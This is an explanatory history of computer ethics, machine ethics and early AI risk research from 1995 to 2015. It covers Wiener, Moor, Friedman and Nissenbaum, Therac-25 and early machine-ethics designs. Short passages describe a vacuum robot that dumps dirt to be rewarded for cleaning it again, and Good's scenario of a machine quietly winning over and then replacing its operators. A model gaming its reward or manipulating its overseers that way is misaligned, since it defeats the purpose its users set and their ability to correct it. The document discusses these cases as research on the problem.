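# Why academic computer ethics and early AI risk research developed separately, 1995–2015

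## Who were the three communities?

Computer ethics, machine ethics and research on the risks of superintelligence are three bodies of work about what can go wrong with computers and intelligent machines. All three grew between about 1995 and 2015, mostly in isolation from one another. Computer ethicists studied the people who build and use computers. Machine ethicists studied how machines themselves should behave. Writers on superintelligence studied machines that nobody had built yet and that people might be unable to control.

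Computer ethics is the academic study of the moral and policy problems raised by the design and use of computers. A typical problem concerns a person's conduct, such as whether someone may copy a program, or an institution's rules, such as what a government agency may store about citizens. Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia, proposed the field in 1976 after he noticed that computers made some of his classroom cases harder, according to the philosopher Terrell Bynum's *Computer and Information Ethics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The field took hold in the 1980s. In 1985 James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, described its task as filling "policy vacuums", which appear when computers let people do things that no rule yet covers. By the end of the century the field had research centres in the United States, England, Poland,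 the Netherlands and Italy, according to Bynum's *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (2000).

Machine ethics is research on making machines that follow moral principles or reason with them. Researchers had in mind care robots for old people, robotic weapons and software companions. They call a machine that acts on moral considerations an artificial moral agent, and philosophers dispute whether any machine can be one. In a top-down approach the designer gives the machine explicit moral principles, while in a bottom-up approach the machine acquires moral behaviour from cases or experience. Some researchers wanted a working product, and others hoped to learn something about ethics by trying to program it. Peter Danielson's book *Artificial Morality* appeared in 1992, but regular meetings began with a workshop at a 2002 conference in Baden-Baden, Germany. The AAAI, the American society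 of AI researchers, hosted a symposium in 2005. Roboethics, a neighbouring branch of applied ethics, deals mainly with the moral problems of building robots. Its first international symposium took place in Sanremo, Italy, in 2004.

The superintelligence-risk community consisted of writers, small institutes and online forums. It grew out of the extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology had discussed artificial intelligence since 1991. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, another member of the list, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which gave the community a base in one university as well as in the San Francisco Bay Area. Yudkowsky's goal was Friendly AI, his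 name for a self-improving AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. The Singularity Institute thought the danger was that an AI indifferent to people might take the scarce resources they need to survive and use them for something else. It dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction.

### The vocabulary of superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can perform the full range of human intellectual tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and deliberately left open how anyone would build one, as Burden et al. (2023) explain in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential, whether from AI or from another source such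 as an asteroid.

The idea of an intelligence explosion connects AGI to superintelligence. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed it in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

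It follows almost directly from Good's definition that such a machine could design a better one. An intelligence explosion also requires that each improvement make the next one quick enough to find, and Good did not argue for that assumption in this passage. Robin Hanson, an economist and a regular on the extropians list, later expected a slower, more gradual process.

Readers often see the passage without its condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends the quotation just before it. The novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the condition in a 1993 essay, reproduced by The Decoder, but thought Good had not taken the argument far enough. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

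Good had gone further elsewhere. Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's director, collected Good's other remarks in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline he posted on the online forum Less Wrong as lukeprog (2012). In 1959 Good wrote that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he warned against relying on the power switch, since a clever machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He also wanted an association to study the matter.

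### A comparison and a timeline

| | Computer ethics | Machine ethics | Superintelligence-risk community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central question | How should people build and use computers? | How can a machine act morally? | How can people avoid catastrophe from machines far smarter than themselves? |
| Typical author | A philosopher or computer scientist who teaches the subject | A philosopher and a computer scientist working together | An independent writer, or a researcher at a small institute |
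| Venue | ETHICOMP and CEPE conferences, journals, textbooks | Workshops, AI symposia, edited volumes | Mailing lists, blogs, institute reports, the Singularity Summit |
| Funding | University posts, some public grants | University posts, research grants | Private donors; a university home at Oxford |
| Time horizon | The present and the next few years | Existing prototypes and the next few decades | An undated future, perhaps decades away |

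The entries describe typical cases. Bynum notes in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that the US National Science Foundation, a public funder, helped pay for a 1991 conference on computing and human values. SIAI's best-known early gift was $100,000 from PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel in 2006.

- **1995:** Maner argues at the ETHICOMP conference that computers create moral problems without precedent.
- **1996:** Yudkowsky, aged 17, publishes the essay "Staring into the Singularity".
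- **1999:** Two professional bodies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, adopt a code of ethics for software engineers.
- **2000:** Yudkowsky founds SIAI.
- **2002:** The Baden-Baden workshop on ethical decision making in people and machines meets for the first time.
- **2005:** The AAAI holds its machine ethics symposium, and Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute.
- **2006:** SIAI holds the first Singularity Summit.
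- **2009:** Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen publish *Moral Machines*, a survey of machine ethics. Yudkowsky's blog posts become the seed of Less Wrong.
- **2011:** Michael and Susan Anderson edit the anthology *Machine Ethics*.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, brings AI researchers and writers on AI risk together in Puerto Rico.

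### Norbert Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the nearest thing the three communities have to a common ancestor. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago on the dangers of automation, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he disputed the widespread belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore step in at any time and change a machine's course.

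Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. It adjusted the weights it gave to different features of a position based on past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine does, but they might understand it too late, and an off switch is of little use to an operator who does not know when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are.

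Wiener then turned to the aims people give machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could win on points but sacrifice the country if its rules for victory differed from what the country wanted. Wiener also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that when people cannot interfere in time, they had better make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly want. The harm in this argument comes from both a wrong purpose and a missed chance to correct it, since a factory owner who checked the warehouse every morning would lose only a few bottles.

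Wiener thought greater intelligence would make matters worse, and he used slavery to explain why. A master wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

### Two readings of Wiener

Bynum presents Wiener as the founder of computer ethics. In his short history, he dates the field to the early 1940s, when Wiener was helping to design an anti-aircraft cannon that could track a plane and calculate its path, and he treats *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) as the field's first great book. Bynum portrays Wiener as a moral philosopher and, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, compares him to Aristotle. In this account, people take in and use information, they flourish when they are free to learn and create, and a just society protects that freedom. The central example is the automatic factory, which might enrich its owners and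 put workers out of their jobs. Wiener met union leaders and managers to discuss what to do. Bynum treats even the war-game machine as a threat to human values such as security and peace.

The claim that Wiener founded computer ethics is persuasive if it means he saw the problems first, but weak if it means the field descended from his work. Computer ethicists seem to have adopted him as their founder after the field already existed, and most of the evidence against descent comes from Bynum. Wiener did not think he was creating a branch of ethics and gave it no name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Maner did not know Wiener's work on the subject when he proposed computer ethics, and Bynum himself describes the years up to the mid-1960s as a time of neglect. The philosopher Müller, in *The History of Digital Ethics*, identifies the forerunner of computer ethics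 as professional ethics, the rules of conduct for people who work with computers.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, took up the same warning as a technical problem. In a 2014 interview quoted in *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), he said that even relatively unintelligent AI systems would require a solution to the "value alignment problem". Two years later, he and three Berkeley colleagues opened *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) with Wiener's sentence, which they presented as one of the earliest explanations of what happens when a powerful autonomous system has an incorrect objective. They took an example from Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

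Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned Wiener's warning into a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ at the start, and the robot has to work it out from what the human does. Wiener told designers to be sure of the purpose before they put it into the machine, whereas this approach leaves the machine uncertain about the purpose and lets it learn.

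Their quotation also uses an ellipsis to omit Wiener's explanation that the machine acts too fast, and too irrevocably, for people to gather the information they would need to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes a similar cut. The shortened quotation keeps Wiener's point about objectives but loses the half of his argument about timing and human oversight.

The older writers on superintelligence paid less attention to Wiener. Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline runs from Samuel Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993 and includes Turing, John von Neumann and Good. Wiener appears in neither the entries nor the references. Muehlhauser, then director of SIAI, called the list incomplete, so the omission proves little about any one writer, but he evidently did not regard Wiener as an obvious forerunner. AI risk researchers, too, seem to have recognized him as one only later.

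Both readings have support in the 1960 article. Its best-known sentence is about the purpose of a machine, while its closing paragraphs are about the individual scientist, who sees only a small part of a process that takes generations and cannot assume that rushing ahead with new powers is always for the better. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) is unusual in presenting both Bynum's Aristotelian reading of Wiener and the reading in which he described value alignment before it had a name.

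### Later labels

"AI ethics" and "AI safety" now name two research communities, the first centred on current social harms and the second on dangers from increasingly capable systems. Neither name describes a community of the 1990s. People at ETHICOMP in 1995 called their work computer ethics, and some later preferred "information ethics" or "digital ethics". Contributors to the extropians list argued about the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would make the future unpredictable.

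The modern names also divide the material differently. Müller dates the ethics of AI as a field to a conference called AGI-Impacts, whose subject many people would now call AI safety, and he includes existential risk from AI in digital ethics. Burden et al. use the name "AI existential safety" for a history that starts with Turing, much as Bynum applied "computer ethics" to Wiener. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI under 2016.

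Machine ethics is the hardest of the three to classify. Machine ethicists wanted to shape what a machine does, as alignment researchers do today, but many were moral philosophers, and they were concerned with care robots and weapons far more often than with superintelligence.

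## How did computer ethics become a university field?

Computer ethics began at universities as a taught subject, and most of its research developed around the teaching. Walter Maner tried out a course at Old Dominion University, mainly for computer science students, and in 1978 he published a *Starter Kit* for other lecturers at his own expense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the 1980 edition contained course descriptions for university catalogues, teaching tips, a case for offering such a course, and discussions of privacy, computer crime, professional codes and "computer decisions". Terrell Bynum attended one of Maner's workshops in 1978 and designed his own course a year later. Bynum, a participant with a stake in the field, also wrote many of the standard histories of these years. Other historians differ on some details. Müller thinks Deborah Johnson, Maner's colleague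 at Old Dominion, was probably the first to use the name "computer ethics".

Johnson moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where she obtained a grant to write teaching modules. She turned them into *Computer Ethics* (1985), the field's first major textbook. It covered software ownership, privacy, the responsibilities of computing professionals, and the fair distribution of technology and power, which remained researchers' main topics for about a decade. The field's best-known essay appeared the same year and also grew out of an effort to attract interest. Bynum, who edited the journal *Metaphilosophy*, recounts that he launched an essay competition on computer ethics in 1983. Moor's *What Is Computer Ethics?* won and opened a special issue in October 1985, which was the journal's best-selling issue up to then.

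### Codes and accreditation

Computing professionals had their own reasons to want such a field. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American society of computer scientists, adopted a code of ethics in 1973 at the urging of Donn Parker, who wrote about computer-aided bank robberies and other computer crimes. It revised the code in the early 1980s and again in 1992. Donald Gotterbarn, who was on the 1992 committee, complained that writers on computer ethics paid little attention to the everyday decisions of people who design and build systems. He wanted the field to be a professional ethics, with standards of good practice like those of doctors or engineers. Philosophers and professionals did work together, and Johnson and Gotterbarn helped write a 1993 guide to making decisions with the new code.

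Accreditation created steady demand for teachers. In the United States, the Computer Sciences Accreditation Board made computer ethics a required part of the undergraduate degrees it approved. The requirement could be very brief. In a set of programme criteria that Feldman posted to an online group for programmers, apparently in 1989, subjects such as algorithms and data structures make up 40 to 60 percent of the computer science requirement. The criteria cover computing's effects on society in one sentence: "The social implications of computing should be included in the program." Still, a department that wanted approval had to find somebody to teach the material. Müller points out that once ethics is an established part of a computing degree, there are jobs for people who teach it and buyers for textbooks.

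A joint task force of the ACM and the IEEE included several units on social and ethical issues in its 1991 model curriculum, according to *Teaching Tools for the Computing Curriculum*. Martin, Huff and colleagues (1996) reported in *A Framework for Implementing and Teaching the Social and Ethical Impact* that most computer science lecturers lacked the expertise to teach such material and that nobody had a strategy for fitting it into existing courses. The ImpactCS project tried to supply one. It brought together 25 philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists in August 1994, some of them experts on accreditation, according to its *Consequences of Computing*. They drew up a grid of ethical issues, such as privacy and property rights, against levels of society, from the individual upwards.

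Their questions came from working life. In *Computing Consequences*, Huff and Martin (1995) asked who is accountable when bugs in medical software kill patients, and whether an impostor on an electronic bulletin board does wrong if some good comes of the deception. Another of the project's questions was whether technical staff should tell a client that they doubt a late, multimillion-dollar project can be finished. A graduate might face any of these within a few years. Such practical questions suited a field that had to justify its place in a crowded degree, and they tied much of its agenda to computers that already existed. Accreditors still shape what is taught by setting required topics. In July 2026 they proposed that every accredited computing programme must also cover the responsible use of AI, with a final decision no earlier than autumn 2027, according to CSAB.

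### Conferences and a journal

People in the field also began to meet regularly. The National Conference on Computing and Values, which Bynum and Maner held in Connecticut in August 1991, drew 400 people from 32 American states and seven other countries. One track was on teaching, and Moor's essay was among its background readings, according to Southern Connecticut State University's *Teaching Computer Ethics*.

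In 1995 Bynum and Simon Rogerson organised ETHICOMP, the first computer ethics conference in Europe, at De Montfort University in Leicester, England, which drew people from fourteen countries. The subject was still obscure outside such gatherings. Stahl and Ess (2015) recall in *20 years of ETHICOMP* that anyone who mentioned an interest in ethics and computing in a pub in 1995 would typically not have been understood. The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven founded another conference series, Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE), in 1997 and the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in 1999. CEPE attracted mainly philosophers and computer scientists from universities, while ETHICOMP deliberately included people who worked in the computer industry. Many researchers went to both.

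By 1999, computer ethics had textbooks, a journal and two conference series, but it had gained little acceptance in philosophy departments. Müller writes that, as far as he could tell, the leading philosophy journals, such as *Mind* and *Ethics*, had never published a paper on digital ethics, and that most specialists worked at marginal institutions or worked on the subject only part of the time. Moor's professorship at Dartmouth was an early exception. The field therefore depended heavily on computing degrees and the computing profession, where people wanted help with problems they recognised.

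### Moor's account of computer ethics

Moor wanted to explain why computers cause so many moral problems when other useful inventions, such as the electric can opener, do not. He argued that computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to carry out any activity that they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. A computer's symbols can stand for anything, so the same machine can handle votes, wages or airline seats. Moor called the computer the nearest thing we have to a universal tool.

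Computers keep giving people new things to do, so policy vacuums keep appearing. Even where rules exist, they may fit the new case badly. Moor thought that trying to derive a new rule from an ethical theory usually fails at first because people do not yet understand what the rule would be about. He called this confusion a conceptual muddle, which has to be cleared up before anyone can write a sensible policy.

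His example was the protection of computer programs. To stop people from taking programs that others have written, lawmakers first have to decide what a program is. It might be an idea, like a mathematical method, which nobody can own. It might also be an expression, like a novel, which copyright traditionally protects, or a process, like a way of making steel, which patents protect. If a rival studies a program and writes another that goes through the same steps in a different programming language, the rival has arguably written a new work if a program is an expression, but has taken the original if it is a process. Even whether the case involves one program or two depends on the answer, so lawmakers cannot establish the facts before choosing their concepts.

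To set a policy, people who have settled on a concept must still decide why programs deserve protection at all, and how to weigh the programmer's reward against other people's freedom to build on the work. Moor thought that people often discover what they value during such arguments. He did not count every misdeed with a computer as a problem for the field. A burglar who steals a computer from an office, for example, breaks a clear rule, and it is incidental that the stolen object is a computer.

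Moor expected the problems to multiply as computers became part of institutions. In the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while people were still voting in more than half the states. The natural question had been how efficiently computers count votes, but now people had to ask whether an election is fair if some voters hear the projected result before they vote.

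### Did computers create new moral problems?

The idea of a policy vacuum left open whether the moral problems were new. Maner argued in his keynote address at ETHICOMP in 1995 that some were. People usually judge an unfamiliar problem by comparing it with a familiar one. Maner thought that some problems with computers have no satisfactory comparison, and that people must then find new values and principles. Johnson disagreed, arguing that computers gave a "new twist" to old problems about privacy, property, power and responsibility. She later accepted that they raise new particular questions, such as whether huge databases threaten privacy, but called these "new species of old moral issues". In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (1999) she also accepted Moor's idea of policy vacuums, and added that people have to evaluate the possibilities of information technology much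 as they do those of other technologies.

One of Moor's cases shows how close Johnson's and Maner's positions were. A bank programmer noticed that interest calculations leave fractions of a cent after rounding, and he had the computer pay them into his own account. The scheme would hardly be worth the trouble with pen and paper. Moor called it an ordinary case of stealing in which the new difficulty was detection. Johnson could say that the wrong is old, and Maner could say that it would not have arisen in this form without computers. Maner's definition of a unique problem includes old problems in a "highly altered form" as well as problems that would not otherwise exist, so it is close to Johnson's idea of a new twist.

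The remaining dispute was whether ethical theory needed new principles, and Maner's argument on this point is weak. A case with no good comparison may be hard to judge, but general principles such as fairness or consent could still apply to it.

The dispute mattered because the field's future seemed to depend on the answer. At the 1999 ETHICOMP conference, Johnson predicted that computer ethics would disappear as a separate subject, because once computers were part of everything, people would handle its questions as ordinary ethics. At the 1995 conference, Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska had predicted that computer ethics would grow into a global ethic for all human actions. She regarded the theories of Jeremy Bentham and Immanuel Kant as responses to the revolution that followed the printing press, and expected the computer revolution to produce a theory of its own. She thought this ethic would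 be global because computer networks cross borders and rules for using them are ineffective unless most users respect them.

The premise about borders is sound, because a country's law on free speech is only a local law on the Internet. But a need for common rules does not mean that people will agree on any, and rules for computer networks would not have to cover all of morality. Bynum sees some confirmation of her prediction in the work of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who proposed that everything that exists is an informational object with at least some moral worth. The broad scope of Floridi's theory does not show that everyone will accept it. Moor expected a middle outcome, in which ethical theory would be "recognizable but reconfigured".

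### Three kinds of bias

In the 1990s some researchers turned from the use of computers to their design. Brey (1998) observed that work on computer ethics usually took the hardware and software as given and asked how people should use or regulate them. Moor had noticed that programs contain value judgements that users never see. His example was SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system. It sometimes suggested an American flight even when a better one was available, and a competitor, Braniff, sued.

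Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the point in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. By this definition, a program that refuses credit to people who never pay their debts is not biased, because the refusal is not unfair. A random fault is not bias either, even if it is unfair to the person affected, because it is not systematic.

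They distinguished bias by where it comes from:

- **Preexisting bias** comes from society, or from the people who order and design the system. A lender might write racial prejudice into the specifications for software that approves loans.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers solve a technical problem. A small screen shows only a few flights at a time, and travel agents tend to book from the first screen. If the ranking rule always puts the same airlines on later screens, those airlines lose business, even if nobody meant them to.
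- **Emergent bias** appears only when people use the system. A bank might install a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

These sources of bias need different remedies. Designers can look for prejudice in a specification and test a ranking rule before release. They cannot find emergent bias by studying the program alone, because it depends on who uses the system and where. Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed that people should judge a system by its freedom from bias as well as by its reliability, accuracy and efficiency. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still cites their classification in describing how algorithmic bias became a full academic subject by the late 1990s.

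### Accountability and the Therac-25

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). AECL had built its earlier models by adding computers to machines that hospitals already used, but it designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. Software took over safety checks that separate hardware had performed on the previous model. One flaw appeared only when an operator corrected a mistyped prescription very quickly. The program could then miss the correction and fire the beam with the wrong settings.

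In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Nissenbaum asked why it is so hard to find anyone who will answer for harm caused by computer systems. Answering for harm differs from paying for it, since an insurer can compensate a victim without anyone explaining what went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also draws this distinction. Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability, and Ethics Unwrapped's teaching case *Therac-25* presents them alongside the Therac-25 accidents.

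She called one barrier the problem of "many hands", in which each person contributes to a failure and can blame someone else. With the Therac-25, a programmer wrote the faulty code, managers at AECL chose to rely on it, and hospital staff ran the machine. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* adds that the operator cannot see that a patient is in trouble if the treatment room camera is unplugged, and that unreported accidents make later ones more likely.

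Another barrier is that people tend to excuse any particular bug because every large program has them. That excuse is weaker in this case. Since errors were to be expected, AECL had good reason to keep an independent safety device, but it chose to leave one out.

People also use the computer as a scapegoat. "The computer made a mistake" may fairly describe an overdose, but people who stop at that explanation don't ask who designed, tested and trusted the machine.

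The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim ownership of their programs, while their licences disclaim responsibility for what the programs do. Ordinary office software is a better example of this than the Therac-25, which fits the other barriers more closely. AECL sold hospitals a medical device, and it settled lawsuits over the accidents out of court.

Leveson and Turner documented six accidents and two software faults but could not get full information about AECL's management or quality controls, as BTW Media notes. Several people and institutions clearly failed, but it is much less clear how to divide the blame among the people inside AECL. Nissenbaum's remedies included clearer standards of care for programmers and strict liability for some defective software, which would make producers pay without victims having to prove negligence.

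### Value-sensitive design

Friedman combined the two lines of work in a 1997 volume she edited, *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*. Its first two chapters are the papers on bias and accountability, and it calls for value-sensitive design to become "part of the culture of computer science", according to its publisher, CSLI Publications. Value-sensitive design means looking for possible harm to human values while designers can still change the system.

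Friedman and her colleagues later described three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more. In a conceptual investigation, they work out what the relevant values mean and whom the system affects, including people who never use it, such as patients whose records it holds. An empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys and observation to find out how people understand those values and how they behave. A technical investigation examines how particular features of the system help or hinder those values.

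Around 2000 Friedman's group applied the method to cookies, the small files through which websites recognise a returning visitor. They started from informed consent, which requires, among other things, that people receive the relevant information, understand it and can freely refuse. They checked successive versions of two popular browsers against these conditions and found that the browsers had improved but still fell short. So they built a tool that showed users what cookies were doing as they browsed, and tested it with users.

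This method is more precise than telling designers to be ethical, since it turns "informed consent" into a list of things a browser does or fails to do. But it gives no general rule for choosing between values. A hospital system that lets every nurse open every record is good for safety and bad for privacy, and designers can use the three investigations to describe that conflict but not to settle it.

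### Machines with goals of their own

In all this work, the purposes computers serve are human ones. Moor thought the central question of the computer revolution was how to mold the logic of computers to serve our purposes better. He also worried about calculations too complex for anyone to check. In 1976 mathematicians used more than a thousand hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody could inspect the whole calculation. Moor noted that the military also used computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons, where there might be no time to confirm the output. This is close to Wiener's concern about speed, but the danger Moor saw was that people might trust a computer that was wrong. He did not consider a computer that calculated correctly but pursued an aim its owners did not share.

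Nissenbaum's work gave computer ethicists a further reason to be cautious about saying that a machine wants or decides something, because such talk could help people blame computers to escape blame themselves. This caution was sensible for the Therac-25, which had no goals and whose makers had serious failures to explain. It was less helpful for thinking about future machines that might choose their own means to an end.

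Teaching also favored existing technology, because a lecturer with a few hours to prepare students for their first jobs had little reason to spend them on machines that did not exist. Maner's 1980 kit had touched on the subject in its discussion of computer decisions, but robots and software agents became regular topics only in the 2000s, when computer ethicists began to write about "agent ethics" and Moor himself called for work on machine ethics.

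## What did machine ethics try to build?

Machine ethicists mostly had modest machines in mind. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) imagined a driverless train that has to choose between a track with five workers on it and a track with a child. They also described how a credit card company's computer blocked Colin Allen's card near the end of a drive from Texas to California because a purchase looked like fraud. Little was at stake in that case, but they asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

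### From virtual games to a moral Turing test

For *Artificial Morality* (1992), the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson wrote small programs that played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Danielson let his players find out one another's principles before they chose. A player that cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return does well in such a game, and defectors cannot exploit it. Danielson argued that a player does better still if it cooperates only when the other player's cooperation depends on its own, because it then takes advantage of players who cooperate with everybody. This result concerns which dispositions benefit a player and leaves open whether it is right to exploit a trusting one.

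"Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000), by Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, examined whether a computer could carry out the ethical theories of Kant or Bentham, and how anyone would recognise success. Allen was a philosopher of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition when an AI journal invited him to write an article. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) recalled that he took his topic from a well-known AI researcher's list of problems philosophers could help with, and asked Varner, an ethicist, to join him.

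To judge success, they adapted Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Since a machine might behave well but talk badly, they proposed showing the interrogator pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with all identifying clues removed. The machine fails if the interrogator can pick it out more often than by chance.

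A machine could fail the moral Turing test by behaving too well. If people return lost wallets only some of the time and the machine always returns them, the interrogator can identify the machine by its honesty. A comparative version of the test removes this penalty by asking the interrogator to pick the less moral of two actions. The machine passes if the interrogator does not pick its action significantly more often than the person's. The standard is still low because people often behave badly, and Michael and Susan Anderson later suggested comparing the machine with a trained ethicist instead, which requires someone to choose the ethicist.

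Philosophers still disagree about whether the test is useful. Bohn defended it in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot returned to the question in 2024, and Bohn replied in 2025. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* raises a different worry, that a test of behaviour might make the word "moral" lose meaning in the way "smart" does when people call a phone smart without supposing that it is thoughtful or wise.

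### The 2005 symposium and Moor's four kinds of agent

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, organised the 2005 AAAI symposium in Arlington, Virginia. Several participants knew one another from the Baden-Baden workshops. The programme lists 19 accepted papers (AAAI, 2005). Proposals included a mobile robot that follows utilitarianism, a machine with Kantian duties, and robots governed by deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission. Other speakers discussed Asimov's laws of robotics and the legal status of a "nonbiological machine". One title, "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us", plays on "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the technologist Bill Joy's pessimistic 2000 essay. None of the titles mentions superintelligence or self-improving machines, but the programme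 includes only papers the organisers accepted.

James Moor, who had defined the task of computer ethics twenty years earlier, also worked out a classification of ethical machines at this time. In the version in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, almost any machine can be an *ethical-impact agent*, because what it does helps or harms somebody. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar are an example, because they reduce camel owners' need to exploit children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. A cash machine pays out the right sum, but it has no general principle of honesty to apply in other situations. An *explicit ethical agent* can work with moral information about many situations and resolve conflicts between principles. Moor imagined a relief robot that decides whom to help first after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina. A *full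 ethical agent*, such as a normal human adult, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which means that its thoughts are about things.

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents. Implicit ones were already common, and full ones might never exist. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. Czyszczoń (2025) examined whether regulators can use Moor's four categories alongside the European Union's AI Act.

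Moor answered the objection that a machine needs consciousness or free will to do ethics by pointing out that a chess program plays well without either. The comparison is limited because the rules of chess determine who has won, whereas people disagree about which moral decisions are good. Moor proposed asking the robot for its reasons and judging those. He took more seriously the objection that machines lack common sense. A robot without it would miss things any person would notice, and might be competent only in a narrow range of situations.

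### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a simple top-down program named after Bentham. For each action, the user lists the people affected and estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each will feel, from 2 to −2, and how likely that is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. For example, an action that is very likely to delight one person (2 × 0.8 = 1.6) and somewhat likely to annoy another slightly (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5) scores 1.1.

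Anyone can check this arithmetic, and the rule explains the recommendation. But the theory behind Jeremy would allow somebody to kill one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. A better theory may have principles that conflict or give no answer. Allen and colleagues pointed out that an action has too many consequences for a machine ever to calculate them all. Simple rules can also demand too much. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, and Moor noted that a robot might have to roam the world preventing accidents in order to obey it.

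In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Allen judged top-down theories "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, apparently by Danielson, disputed this. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had programmed the doctrine of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect but not as a means. They chose it because it matched the judgements people in many different groups make about runaway trolleys. Their program could also output the reasons for its decisions. So a single well-chosen principle may be workable in a limited domain even if a complete moral theory is not.

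In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples, or programmers let simulated agents compete and keep the successful ones. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed at the 2005 symposium that a household robot search the web for what people usually do and think, and follow the majority. Such a robot could handle situations nobody had written a rule for, but the majority can be wrong, and owners may want a machine to behave better than average. Allen and colleagues compared the moral training of machines to raising children, which does not reliably produce good people. Agents that evolve in a simulation may also behave differently in the physical world.

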